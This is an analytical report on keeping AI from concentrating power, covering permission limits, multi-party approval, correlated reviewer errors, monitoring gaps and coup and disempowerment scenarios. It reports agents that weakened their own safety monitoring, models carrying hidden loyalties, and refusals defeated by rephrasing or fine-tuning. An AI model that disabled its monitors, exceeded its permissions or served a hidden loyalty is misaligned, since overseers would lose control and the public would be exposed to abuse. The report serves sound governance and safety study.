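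The loan model from the start of the report shows that a system can stay within all three boundaries and still concentrate power. Suppose it decides 10,000 household applications a day and nobody reviews its decisions. The bank can correct a wrong refusal the next day, separate software holds the money, and the model cannot change its own permissions. Yet the model's control mass is 10,000, while the credit committee's is 20. The head of credit, whose yearly choice of a cut-off also came to 10,000, only matches the model.

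The proof excludes such cases because it covers only "sovereignty-relevant subspaces", the areas in which people must authorise irreversible acts, release critical resources and approve expansion. The proof's conditions already give people the final say in those areas, so Shu and Wei's conclusion that people have more control there than AI does adds very little to what they assumed.

Decisions outside those areas can have large effects when they add up. Suppose a bank's model cuts the overdraft limits of 50,000 small businesses by 2% a week. A manager could reverse any single cut in a minute. After a year the limits have fallen by 65%, and some of the businesses have closed for good. None of the model's decisions belonged on a list of irreversible ones. A cap on the total reduction would catch this, for example by requiring a person's approval before any customer's overdraft limit falls by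 more than 10% in a year. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training AI to follow written principles, includes a specification that applies the same caution to the gradual accumulation of resources, influence and capabilities as to single drastic acts.

The third boundary also has a mathematical gap, because it limits how fast the authority to expand may grow but not the total expansion. Suppose a bank lets its AI system add ten servers in the first month without asking, and raises this allowance by one server each month. If ε is one server a month, the system never breaks the rule, but after ten years it has added 8,340 servers. If ε is zero, the allowance stays at ten a month, and the system still adds 1,200 servers in ten years and keeps going. A ceiling on the total number of servers, which only an outsider could raise, would close the gap. Shu and Wei do require someone outside to set and review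 ε. A vigilant reviewer could stop the growth, but the protection would then come from the reviewer rather than the rate limit.

Finally, all three boundaries could hold at a bank where one executive personally authorises every irreversible act. The theorem concerns whether the dominant actor is a person or an AI system, and it gives no reason to expect that people will share authority with one another.

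The practical case for the boundaries largely survives these failures, because irreversible losses add up. A fallible system that takes fewer irreversible actions causes fewer such losses, whoever has the larger control mass.

### Least privilege

Software can enforce many of these limits with methods older than modern AI. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is that every program and user should have only the permissions needed for the job. In their example, an airline lets reservation agents book and cancel seats but not print passenger lists, so that a police request for a list goes to the right level of management. Similarly, a lending model needs to read application forms and write scores. If it has no permission to send money, a fault can't make it do so, and auditors have one fewer program to examine after a suspicious payment.

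Banks would have to apply this principle to agents as well as to the employees who use them. *Artificial Id* (2026), a paper on agents that adapt their own goals, recommends giving an agent its own credentials instead of all of its user's permissions. Those credentials should specify which resources the agent may use, for what kinds of action, for how long and within what budget, and someone else should be able to revoke them. An agent that books travel for the treasurer would then be unable to access the reserve account, even though the treasurer can.

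Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend that software refuse any action that nobody has expressly allowed. If an administrator forgets to list a permission that an agent needs, the agent's work stops and someone complains. If the system instead allows every action not on a forbidden list, a forgotten entry leaves a gap that may go unnoticed for years.

Permissions can change, which makes them hard to check. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that checking a file's list of permitted readers is not enough to establish whether an employee called O'Hara can read it, because O'Hara may be able to change the list, or change who can change it. Similarly, an agent that cannot move money but can edit the table of people who approve transfers has more power than its job description suggests. The third boundary therefore has to cover every permission that lets an agent change other permissions, as well as the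 settings of any software that monitors the agent. In October 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. Denying an agent access to the settings prevents it from changing them even if it misreads its instructions, whereas a rule against such changes depends on the agent reading it correctly.

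### Approval by several key holders

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege is that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one. Different people or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Bank safe-deposit boxes and the two-person rules for nuclear weapons described earlier work this way.

In the general version, any k of n key holders can release an action. Cryptography can enforce this rule, for example by splitting a key into five parts so that any three can rebuild it and any two reveal nothing. Suppose each key holder wrongly approves 5% of bad requests and is unreachable 10% of the time, independently of the others. The middle column of the table assumes everyone is reachable.

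| Approvals needed | Bad requests that pass | Requests that stall because too few people are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 19% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of five approvals is better than requiring two of two in both respects, though it takes more staff time. Requiring all five is safest in theory, but two requests in five would stall, and a bank facing such delays would soon create a way around the rule.

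### Reviewers who rely on the same summary

The table multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the key holders make their mistakes independently. Suppose two reviewers each miss 50 of 1,000 bad actions. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same action only two or three times, or 0.25% of the time. But suppose both read the same AI-written summary instead of the original documents, and the summary leaves out the problem in 45 of the 1,000 cases. Both reviewers then miss all 45, or at least 4.5% of the bad actions. The second reviewer doubles the reviewing work and catches almost none of the bad actions that the first one missed.

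Communications of the ACM reports that in a 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the people who had to sign a transfer saw what looked like a routine transaction and approved it without checking the full details on a separate device. The thieves had altered the transaction behind the display, so each extra signature added very little protection.

Engineers have long hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. Butler and Finelli calculated how much this would matter for three programs that run once a second and vote on each answer, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error per run. If errors are independent, the vote has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing within an hour. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

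Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing the work with each other. The programs were very good, and six made no errors in a million tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, while their individual failure rates imply only about 126 such cases if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together. Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding of geometry, and programs from both universities had faults in common. The students made similar mistakes apparently because some parts of the problem were difficult for everyone.

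AI reviewers also tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while nine independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by the formula for correlated forecasters given earlier, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. If two AI reviewers each missed 5% of bad actions and their errors were equally correlated, about 2.1% of bad actions would get past both, eight times as many as with independent errors.

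Kohli also tested whether the models had found the same items difficult. Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed about each item, whereas Jo and colleagues had to rely on the models' own answers. Difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel and an independent one, or 14% with a finer scale. The true share could be larger, because some items may be easy for people but hard for any model. Changing the type of AI may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and models built specifically to make decisions.

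A bank can do better by giving its reviewers different evidence. One could read the AI summary while the other reads the original file or calls the customer. The bank can also measure how often both reviewers fail instead of multiplying their separate error rates. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.25% of bad requests get past both reviewers, it would have to plant about 1,200 bad requests and find that at least one reviewer caught each of them.

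### Delay, rollback and records

A delay before an irreversible act leaves time to cancel it. Suppose a bank's checks find 10% of bad payments within a minute and 80% within a day. Holding payments for a day instead of a minute would let the bank stop eight times as many bad ones, but honest customers would have to wait too. The bank might therefore delay only large payments to new recipients. It could also delay changes to an agent's permissions, which are seldom urgent.

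Delaying an action is useless unless someone checks for problems in the meantime, and checking is much less useful if the action can finish first. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, describes a system that watches agents for signs of unwanted behaviour. The system runs separately from the agent, so an action may be complete before the system detects a problem, and stopping the agent does not undo the action. OpenAI also warns that the monitoring can miss problems and tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

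Rollback means restoring an earlier state. It works well for a bank's own records if the bank saved a copy before the agent changed them, but less well for effects outside the bank, such as money the recipient has already withdrawn. Restoring yesterday's records also erases today's correct entries, so anyone who can roll back the records can also destroy information. An agent that can make changes should not also control the saved copies.

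A reliable record of who did what lets people find mistakes and hold someone responsible. One common design gives every entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. Anyone who alters an old entry must recalculate all the later codes, and the latest code will then no longer match a copy held by an outsider. The outside copy is essential. Saltzer and Schroeder compared a tamper record to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can break into the cabinet only by leaving visible damage. They warned that a clever attacker can repair the damage inside a computer, including the record of it. Even a perfect record can contain entries that were false when written, because it shows only that nobody has changed them since.

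### When doing nothing is also irreversible

All these methods favour waiting, refusing or asking someone, which is safe only when inaction does little harm. For example, an electricity company's AI might detect that a damaged line could start a wildfire. Shu and Wei list the shutdown of critical infrastructure as an irreversible decision, so under the first boundary the AI is not allowed to cut the power by itself. A cut could kill someone who depends on a breathing machine at home. But the damage from a fire would also be irreversible, and the fire may start before anyone responds to the AI's request for approval.

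Suppose a power cut causes $1 million of harm and a fire causes $100 million. If the company waits for a person to cut the power, half of all fires start before that person can act. The person never makes a mistake, and so cuts the power only when the danger is real.

| Share of alarms that are real | Average cost of cutting at once | Average cost of waiting for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 million | $0.5 million |
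| 2% | $1 million | $1 million |
| 5% | $1 million | $2.5 million |

If more than about 2% of alarms are real, requiring human approval does more harm than good, even if the person approving makes no mistakes. The specification in *SIGMA* recommends accepting a worse average result to avoid irreversible harm, on the grounds that "missed opportunities can usually be revisited". That is sensible for most loans and payments, but a company cannot revisit a missed chance to prevent a fire.

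The company can handle some of these cases by authorising automatic power cuts in advance. Its engineers could allow a cut to one line under stated conditions of wind and damage, for at most 30 minutes, after which a person must decide whether to continue. An ordinary fuse also cuts power without human approval, but people don't consider it a dominant actor, because they chose the conditions and it cannot change them. The comparison is weaker if an AI model's estimate of the danger triggers the cut, since the model then has some discretion. Limits on the area and duration would still reduce the harm from its mistakes.

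The company can also make the cut less harmful, such as by supplying batteries to customers who rely on medical equipment. This would often be better than arguing over who may authorize the cut. Safety engineers prepare in a similar way when they choose what a machine does in case of doubt. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red whenever its two programs disagreed, which is safe because a train can stop. An aircraft can't stop in the air. When the two programs controlling the flaps and slats of an Airbus A310 disagreed, the system disconnected itself, which was acceptable only because the crew had backup procedures for flying and landing without it. Even a door may need different defaults in each direction. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* uses the example of a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out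 but lets people inside leave.

Emergency exceptions carry a risk of their own, because they can expand and become normal. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) notes that emergency powers, from the Roman dictatorship to modern constitutions, have tended to do this when the conditions that kept them in check weakened. After a bad fire season, the electricity company might extend automatic cuts from one line to a whole district, and from 30 minutes to a day. If each exception expires after a year, the engineers have to justify it again, using a record of how many cuts it caused and how many of the alarms were real. They will seldom know for certain which alarms were real, because when a cut prevents a fire, there is no fire to confirm the alarm.

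## Keeping authority spread among people, companies and branches of government

An organisation could meet all the technical limits in the previous section and still have one person authorise everything. In a bank that may be tolerable, because customers can leave and a regulator can bar the chief executive. A national government has no regulator above it. A constitution formally limits its power, but rulers have also had to show restraint because they can do very little without other people's help. Several researchers argue that AI could end this dependence.

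### The need for other people's cooperation

The argument has four premises:

- Whoever rules a country needs officials, soldiers and workers, who can refuse, delay or warn others.
- AI will become able to do most of their work.
- The AI systems that replace them will obey a small group, or only a small group will have the strongest systems.
- Everyone else will be unable to take the power back.

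An article in Lawfare, an American legal publication, explains why people who carry out a president's orders sometimes resist. Their employer is not allowed to punish them for refusing to break the law, a later president's prosecutors could charge them, and they have their own political and moral views. An AI system has no job to lose and cannot be sent to prison, so the first two reasons don't apply to it.

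Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that the real constraint on American presidents has always been practical rather than constitutional, because no president can follow what nearly three million employees in 400 agencies are doing. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein thinks AI could change this. A model trained on a president's speeches and orders could check whether every memo agrees with them, and could produce a presidential "opinion" on subjects the president has never thought about, such as wetland permits. In 2025 the Trump administration used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify federal employees' replies to an email about their future in government, and Meta could not have refused because anyone can run that model.

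Rozenshtein also describes Project Maven, a military programme in which 20 people using AI analyse as much video as 2,000 did before. Suppose a government orders its analysts to track opposition politicians, and each analyst has an independent 0.1% chance of exposing the order. The chance that at least one exposes it is 86% with 2,000 analysts but 2% with 20, even though each analyst is as willing to expose it as before. The calculation overstates the protection a large group provides, since governments select people for loyalty and colleagues influence one another, but having fewer participants still means fewer chances of a leak.

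Officials also enforce valid laws leniently. Suppose a minor offence carries a $500 fine and the police catch one offender in 100, so offenders pay $5 per offence on average. If AI detects every offence, the average rises to $500 even though the law has not changed. Rozenshtein points out that legislators often set penalties assuming prosecutors will ignore trivial cases. An AI system that followed the law exactly would remove that leniency, so making AI obey the law would replace only part of what officials' discretion used to do.

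In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Gunitsky (2026) doubts that automation can free rulers from depending on other people. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the AI, and a ruler cannot judge their technical work. During a revolt, they could delay an alert or weaken a surveillance system without anyone in the palace noticing. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who eventually sold the throne. Russia has already exempted technology workers from conscription to keep them in the country.

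The 20 analysts are less likely to expose the order than 2,000 people would be, but if the objection is right, each of them would be harder for the government to replace. Whether this protects the public depends on what the engineers want, and a small group may prefer more power for itself to a fairer government. Gunitsky also assumes that AI systems will need human maintenance for the foreseeable future, but at Anthropic, Claude was already leading about a quarter of research and development in August 2026, though under human supervision.

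Officials who still have power can resist their own replacement. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. The power to refuse can serve bad causes as well as good ones, and here it protected some corrupt officials.

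Feldstein and Joshi (2026) argue in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that AI helps citizens organise and makes corruption harder to hide, but also gives autocrats scale, speed and efficiency. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) see inherent weaknesses in automated repression. These are good reasons to doubt that the first autocrats to adopt AI will become secure, but weaker reasons to think that the balance of power between citizens and autocrats will stay the same once AI can replace soldiers as well as censors.

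### Loyalty and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2025, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power and identifies three dangers. Leaders could openly build AI systems loyal only to them. For example, a president could order a military system to follow the president rather than the law. A developer could hide a loyalty in a model that other people then adopt, so that an army's software secretly serves a company executive. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

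Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access to AI systems need different remedies. Publishing a military system's instructions could reveal an open loyalty to the president, but would not reveal a loyalty secretly trained into it. Giving the legislature a copy of the model would address exclusive access, but if the model has a hidden loyalty, its advice to the legislature would serve someone else's interests.

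### Losing influence without a seizure of power

People could also lose influence without anyone trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments and markets serve people tolerably well mainly because both depend on people. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff the administration and fight wars. In the United States, wages and other payments for work make up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI does the work, people lose their main source of income, and governments lose a reason to keep them educated, healthy and cooperative.

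If a government gets 90% of its revenue from taxes on people's work and spending, a strike that halves those taxes costs it 45% of its total revenue. If AI companies provide 90% of the revenue instead, the same strike costs it 5%. People still have the right to strike and vote, but the government loses less by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army without taxing ordinary people heavily.

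Norway is a counterexample, since it found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy. Its democratic institutions were already strong when the money arrived, which suggests that timing matters and that economic dependence on citizens is not the only thing that keeps governments responsive. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians to work as teachers, judges and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that would need none of them, and there is no precedent for such a state.

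*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. This assumption may not hold, because workers who lose their jobs still have votes for some time and could use them to slow automation. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that companies would spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and opinion, and that countries which held back would fall behind rivals. Voter resistance and these opposing pressures both exist, but nobody has measured which is stronger.

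### How likely a takeover by a few people is

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a forum post by the pseudonymous author nonplus, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. By contrast, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country today earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%, although almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections.

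The 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. For someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both conditions hold, the risk is about 11.5%, plus whatever risk remains if they don't. The estimate is one person's considered judgement, based partly on intuition and partly on a simple model whose inputs are also intuitions, and nonplus gives wide ranges. The comparison between routes is more useful than the total.

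In nonplus's estimate, presidents, prime ministers and dictators figure in most of these outcomes. Two routes contribute the most: an autocracy could pull ahead of democratic countries in AI, or a democracy's leader could team up with a top AI company. Routes that involve a company leader alone add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could notice the company's growing power and step in.

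That reasoning has some recent support. In June 2026 the American government barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Gunitsky says the company complied by shutting them off for every customer until the end of the month. But a government can block sales more easily than it can detect how a company uses a model internally. Cotra compares the need for defensive AI to the police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. A government that depends on one company's AI for its defence may be unable to act against that company. The 8% also leaves out company leaders who gain power as a president's partner.

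If nonplus is roughly right about the routes, measures that strengthen the government against AI companies address the smaller part of the problem and could worsen the larger part. The choice of threshold also matters. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* sets no number of people. Its definition requires that a small group has severely disempowered most others in a way that has become entrenched. A ruling party with a core of 500 people could meet that definition but would not count toward the 23%.

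### Separating those who write, apply and judge the rules

*Why AI Needs a Separation of Powers* (Mann, 2026) starts from the problem of a single algorithm that sets its own rules, applies them and decides whether the results are acceptable. Governments have long divided these tasks among legislatures, executives and courts. In a disability benefits system, a legislature could set the conditions, an agency's software could apply them and a tribunal with its own staff could hear appeals. This division is meant to stop one AI system, or the person it obeys, from controlling a whole decision.

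Suppose the agency's software wrongly refuses 5% of valid claims and everyone appeals. A tribunal that independently misses one error in ten leaves 0.5% of valid claims wrongly refused. If the tribunal uses a copy of the agency's model with the same information, it will probably confirm nearly all the errors. The tribunal is also not independent if it sees only the agency's summary of each case, or if the minister who runs the agency chooses its members. If only one in ten wrongly refused claimants appeals, even a perfect tribunal leaves 4.5% of valid claims refused.

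Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, want to extend checks and balances from individual systems to society. They would treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor beside people, states and enterprises, and divide authority over them among many institutions. They do not claim that AI is conscious or a legal person. They usefully ask where AI changes the balance between the other three. But calling software an actor could obscure responsibility, because an agency may then find it easier to avoid naming the official who chose the software's rules. The three writers assume a liberal democracy with a market economy, so their proposed checks offer little help if an autocracy takes the lead.

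### Several providers

Buying AI from several independent companies protects a government from a supplier that raises its prices, withdraws its model or has built a hidden loyalty into it. The United Arab Emirates plans to have AI agents run half of federal government operations within two years, but Gunitsky writes that OpenAI and Oracle will operate the country's main AI data centre under American law. A second supplier from another country would make a sudden shutdown less damaging.

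Having several providers may also protect citizens from their government, depending on how many of them must agree to a request. Suppose each provider would refuse a particular abusive request 90% of the time, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance that the request goes ahead |
|---|---|
| One provider | 10% |
| Five providers, any one is enough | 41% |
| Five providers, two have to agree | 8% |
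| Five providers, all have to agree | 0.001% |

A government that can ask five companies is more likely to find a willing one than a government with a single supplier. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The administration told agencies to stop using Claude, and OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits, but a supplier has little power to impose limits if the customer can easily replace it.

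Requiring agreement works for acts that governments can break into separate approvals, but it is impractical for ordinary paperwork. For example, a government could launch a cyberattack only if systems from two companies both identify the target as military. The table also assumes that the models' errors are independent, which is optimistic given the similar errors described earlier. Cotra adds that developers are likely to train the AI systems of rival militaries in broadly similar ways. If those systems all had goals of their own, they might cooperate against the governments they were supposed to protect.

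### Sharing access to strong models

Sharing access to the strongest AI directly addresses the danger that only a few people will have it. In an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar, one of the researchers behind *AI-Enabled Coups*, supports giving several branches of government the best AI systems and building AI tools that help people understand what is happening. A legislature could use a strong model to examine a 5,000-page defence budget or to check an agency's claim that a surveillance programme is lawful. Without one, its staff would have to supervise software that works much faster than they do.

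Giving a legislature the same AI models as the executive does not give it equal power. If a ministry can afford to run 100,000 copies of a model and a parliamentary committee can afford only 100, the committee will always have to choose which small part of the ministry's work to examine. The ministry may also withhold data. Rozenshtein notes that secrecy laws already make Congress depend on the executive for the information it needs to oversee national security. Access to models is useful only to a legislature that can demand documents and refuse funding. That access also has to include models that developers keep for internal use, since those may be stronger than any on sale.

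### Rules for government use and expiry dates

Legislatures can forbid some uses of AI and require explicit permission for others. Rozenshtein suggests Congress could authorise powerful systems before the executive uses them, and require explanations for critical decisions and human involvement in making them. An independent inspector general with technical staff and access to secret systems could check compliance. These rules address the danger of AI that serves a leader instead of the law.

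The leader restrained by the rules would often be the one carrying them out. Rozenshtein expects presidents to veto limits on their own power, interpret them narrowly or keep the relevant systems secret, and warns that human involvement could turn into rubber-stamping. RAND's proposed minimum of human participation has the same weakness if the leader selects the humans. Inspectors general are also vulnerable, as President Trump showed in January 2025 when he dismissed more than a dozen in one night.

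When a power has an expiry date, whoever wants to keep it must get it renewed. Rozenshtein suggests ending emergency declarations after 30 or 60 days unless someone renews them. The United States was under more than 40 continuing national emergencies in 2025. By law each lapses after a year, but the president can renew it without Congress, and presidents have kept one about Iran in force since 1979. To end an emergency against the president's wishes, Congress generally needs enough votes to override a veto, which is 290 of the 435 House members and 67 of the 100 senators. If renewal required Congress's approval, a bare majority in either chamber could end an emergency by refusing to approve it.

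The benefit of an expiry date depends almost entirely on who may renew the power and whether the agency can still stop using it. Rozenshtein imagines a two-day cyberattack that leads to permanent surveillance of networks and payments. If an agency has dismissed 5,000 investigators and runs everything through that surveillance system, legislators may renew the power every 60 days because they see no alternative. A useful expiry rule would shut down access and delete the collected data when the legal authority ends, and would require the agency to show in advance that it could do its essential work without the system.

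A legislature that has to renew 300 permissions every two months will probably approve them in bulk without reading them. It could reserve short expiry periods for exceptional powers, such as domestic military deployment, and allow several years for software that schedules hospital appointments.

### Competition law

Provider diversity and shared access both require rival companies, which competition law helps to preserve. Authorities can block mergers, prevent a cloud provider from favouring its own models and require companies to let customers take their data elsewhere. These powers matter most before one company is far ahead.

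Antitrust cases are slow. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the court decided on remedies in September 2025. If AI capability doubled every six months, it would double about ten times during a case of that length, and the market at the end would have little in common with the one described in the original complaint. Competition law also generally permits a company to grow by making a better product, and it does little to address a model that a company uses internally and never sells.

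Keeping authority spread among companies can also conflict with safety. If three companies agree to delay their strongest models for six months, the agreement could give governments time to prepare, but it could also illegally limit supply. Governments could permit narrow agreements on testing and still ban agreements about prices or customers. A company might still use the exception to slow a competitor, so the authority granting it would need to understand the technology.

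### Models that refuse to help seize power

Developers could restore some of the lost resistance by training AI to refuse. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids the model to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have needed and to refuse, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether people are gaining power by a fair process, remain accountable and act openly. OpenAI promises in its Model Spec not to let anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life.

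Such training responds to the fear that AI workers will do whatever the people in charge want, but it may not be reliable enough. Suppose a model refuses 95% of orders to track opposition politicians. That is better than the 86% chance that one of the 2,000 analysts would expose the order. But the government can quietly rephrase the request, and if each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten attempts will succeed. A wording that works on one copy of the model will probably work on thousands. Human analysts also remember earlier attempts and talk to one another, whereas a copy that starts afresh may have no record that another copy has just refused.

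A ruler could also divide the work into tasks that each look harmless. One agent compiles public speeches, another matches faces and a third updates a travel database, but none has enough information to identify the project's purpose. An agent that refuses a task needs a way to report it to someone outside the government department that requested it, or the department can keep trying until it succeeds.

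The developer has other ways around the rule. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but not some models for specialised uses, and people planning to seize power would have good reason to want a specialised one. Anyone with an open model's parameters can train away its refusals. A model with a hidden loyalty could refuse everyone except the person it serves.

A model that refused perfectly would raise a different problem, because the company that wrote its principles would decide which government orders are legitimate. In a disputed election, each side might call the other's orders a coup, and a model used by half the civil service could settle the dispute by refusing one side's orders. Refusal is therefore easiest to defend in flagrant cases, such as an order to cancel an election, and when legislators and courts can contest the principles beforehand.

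### Anthropic's shares and trust

Anthropic's own ownership shows how a company can divide authority without making clear how much one part can restrain another. The company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, as Fortune described it in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, distributes control as follows:

| Who | What they control |
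|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of a majority of the board |
| A company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, through a single share |
| Public shareholders | Almost nothing |

The trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly, so they have less to gain from a quick profit. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing their vote. The founders' control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

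The trust can restrain the founders through its power over the board, which normally appoints and dismisses a company's managers. That power has no end date but can be amended, so the protection depends on how hard it is to amend. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. If the founders' special share counted toward that supermajority, their 50.1% of the votes would give them much of what they needed.

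Fewer than seven people may also be enough to exercise the founders' control. If the seven founders decide by majority within their company, any four can decide whatever the special share controls. If only three remain, two are enough. The founders' pledge to give away equity weakens their motive to take risks for money, but it also means they could keep control while bearing a much smaller part of any loss.

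Herbst (2026) reports in *Fourteen to One* that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion and began trading on 19 November. At the close that day, about 5,300 founders and employees held shares worth $433 billion, or about $82 million each on average, though the founders' holdings probably raise that average a great deal. Employees who could refuse to build something dangerous therefore have a lot to lose if the share price falls, but many are also rich enough to resign.

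None of this gives the public a say. In September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority that could receive reports or impose penalties. At Anthropic, the value of such an audit would depend on whether directors elected by the trust would act against the founders when doing so could cost the company billions. The legal documents allow the directors to do this, but cannot establish whether they would.

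### The case for a single project

Some people think that spreading advanced AI around would be more dangerous than concentrating it. Suppose AI makes it possible to design a pandemic virus, and each organisation with full access has an independent 1% chance of letting someone release one. The risk of a release is 1% with one organisation and about 18% with 20. Other holders of the same AI may be unable to stop the virus. Propaganda and surveillance are different, since a rival with equally good AI may be able to expose or block them. One can therefore favour wide access to AI that helps people investigate their government and very narrow access to AI that helps them design viruses, but this is difficult to put into practice because one general model can often do both.

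Rival projects may also race. If testing takes three months and the first company to release wins most of the market, a company that tests alone risks losing that market to one that doesn't. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled such a contest in *Racing to the Precipice* and found that more teams, and more hostility between them, can make disaster more likely. They also found that teams may take greater risks when they know more about one another's progress, so openness alone may not make the race safer.

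Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence was too important to leave to start-ups, and expected the American government to take charge of a central project. Such a project could pool computing power, protect its models better and set its own pace. It might also keep democracies ahead of an autocracy, which nonplus considers one of the two largest dangers.

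A central American AI project would increase the risk of concentrated power by bringing a head of government and the leading developers together by design. Hadshar and Davidson argued in December 2024 that merging Western projects would probably concentrate power, while its effects on racing and security were unclear. A central project might frighten China into racing faster, and a spy would need only one successful theft to get everything the project had. An engineer who objected to the project would have no rival employer to join, and the public would have no independent laboratory to contradict the project's statements about safety.

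The number of AI projects is separate from the number of people who control each one. If three companies are each fully controlled by their founder, three people can each release a dangerous model without anyone else's consent. If there were instead a single project that needed approval from five of nine commissioners, chosen by the legislature, the courts and several governments, no one could release a model alone. That design is worth considering for the small set of capabilities that any one holder could use to kill millions. For the rest of AI, it would give nine commissioners enormous influence over everyone's work, and a president might be able to replace nine people more easily than an entire industry.

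### Checks that cannot stop anything

Adding an institution is no use if decisions can go ahead without its approval. A review panel that hears only from the executive, which can also dismiss its members, might delay each of 1,000 decisions by five days without stopping any. A court that heard from the people affected and could suspend the 50 most serious decisions for five days each would cause a twentieth of the total delay and could prevent real harm. Its judges would also need job security and their own access to the evidence.

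Some decisions happen too fast for the president or Congress to review them first. Rozenshtein imagines a foreign system probing the American electricity grid at 3:47 in the morning. Within three minutes, American AI has disabled air defences and disrupted power grids abroad. An officer learns of this a minute later, the president at breakfast, and leaders in Congress from the news. Even if the president were required to inform Congress, the report might come after a war had begun.

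Congress could still divide this authority if it acted before the attack. It could let the system disconnect an intruder or isolate part of the American network by itself, but require two named officials to approve any action against a foreign grid. That permission would expire after 60 days unless both chambers renewed it. These limits would slow a counterattack, which could matter in some emergencies. For most intrusions, cutting the connection would give the officials time to identify the intruder.

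## What makes a limit externally reviewable

A limit on authority is externally reviewable when someone outside the restricted party's control can check whether that party keeps to it and can act on a breach. For example, Congress could require two named officials to approve any attack on a foreign power grid, but the rule would protect nobody if Congress could not find out whether the officials had approved an attack. Most arrangements that governments and AI companies discussed in 2026 meet only part of this standard.

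### Five tests

Suppose a bank whose model decides 10,000 loan applications a day promises that people will review the refusals. Whether outsiders can hold the bank to its promise depends on five tests:

| Test | A promise that fails | A promise that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the limit precise enough to break? | "Appropriate human oversight" | An employee reads the full file before any refusal goes out |
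| Is there evidence the bank cannot edit? | A monthly summary by the credit department | Records of each review, copied every night to the regulator |
| Is there a reviewer the bank cannot dismiss? | A consultant on a yearly contract | An inspector whom the regulator appoints and pays |
| Does the reviewer get access in time to matter? | A report 18 months later | Any file within two days |
| Does a breach have a consequence? | A letter expressing concern | No more automated refusals until the bank complies |

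The five tests show only whether outsiders can enforce a limit, not whether the limit is wise. An employee can read the whole file and still refuse a good applicant, and the burden of requiring a full reading for every refusal may outweigh the benefit.

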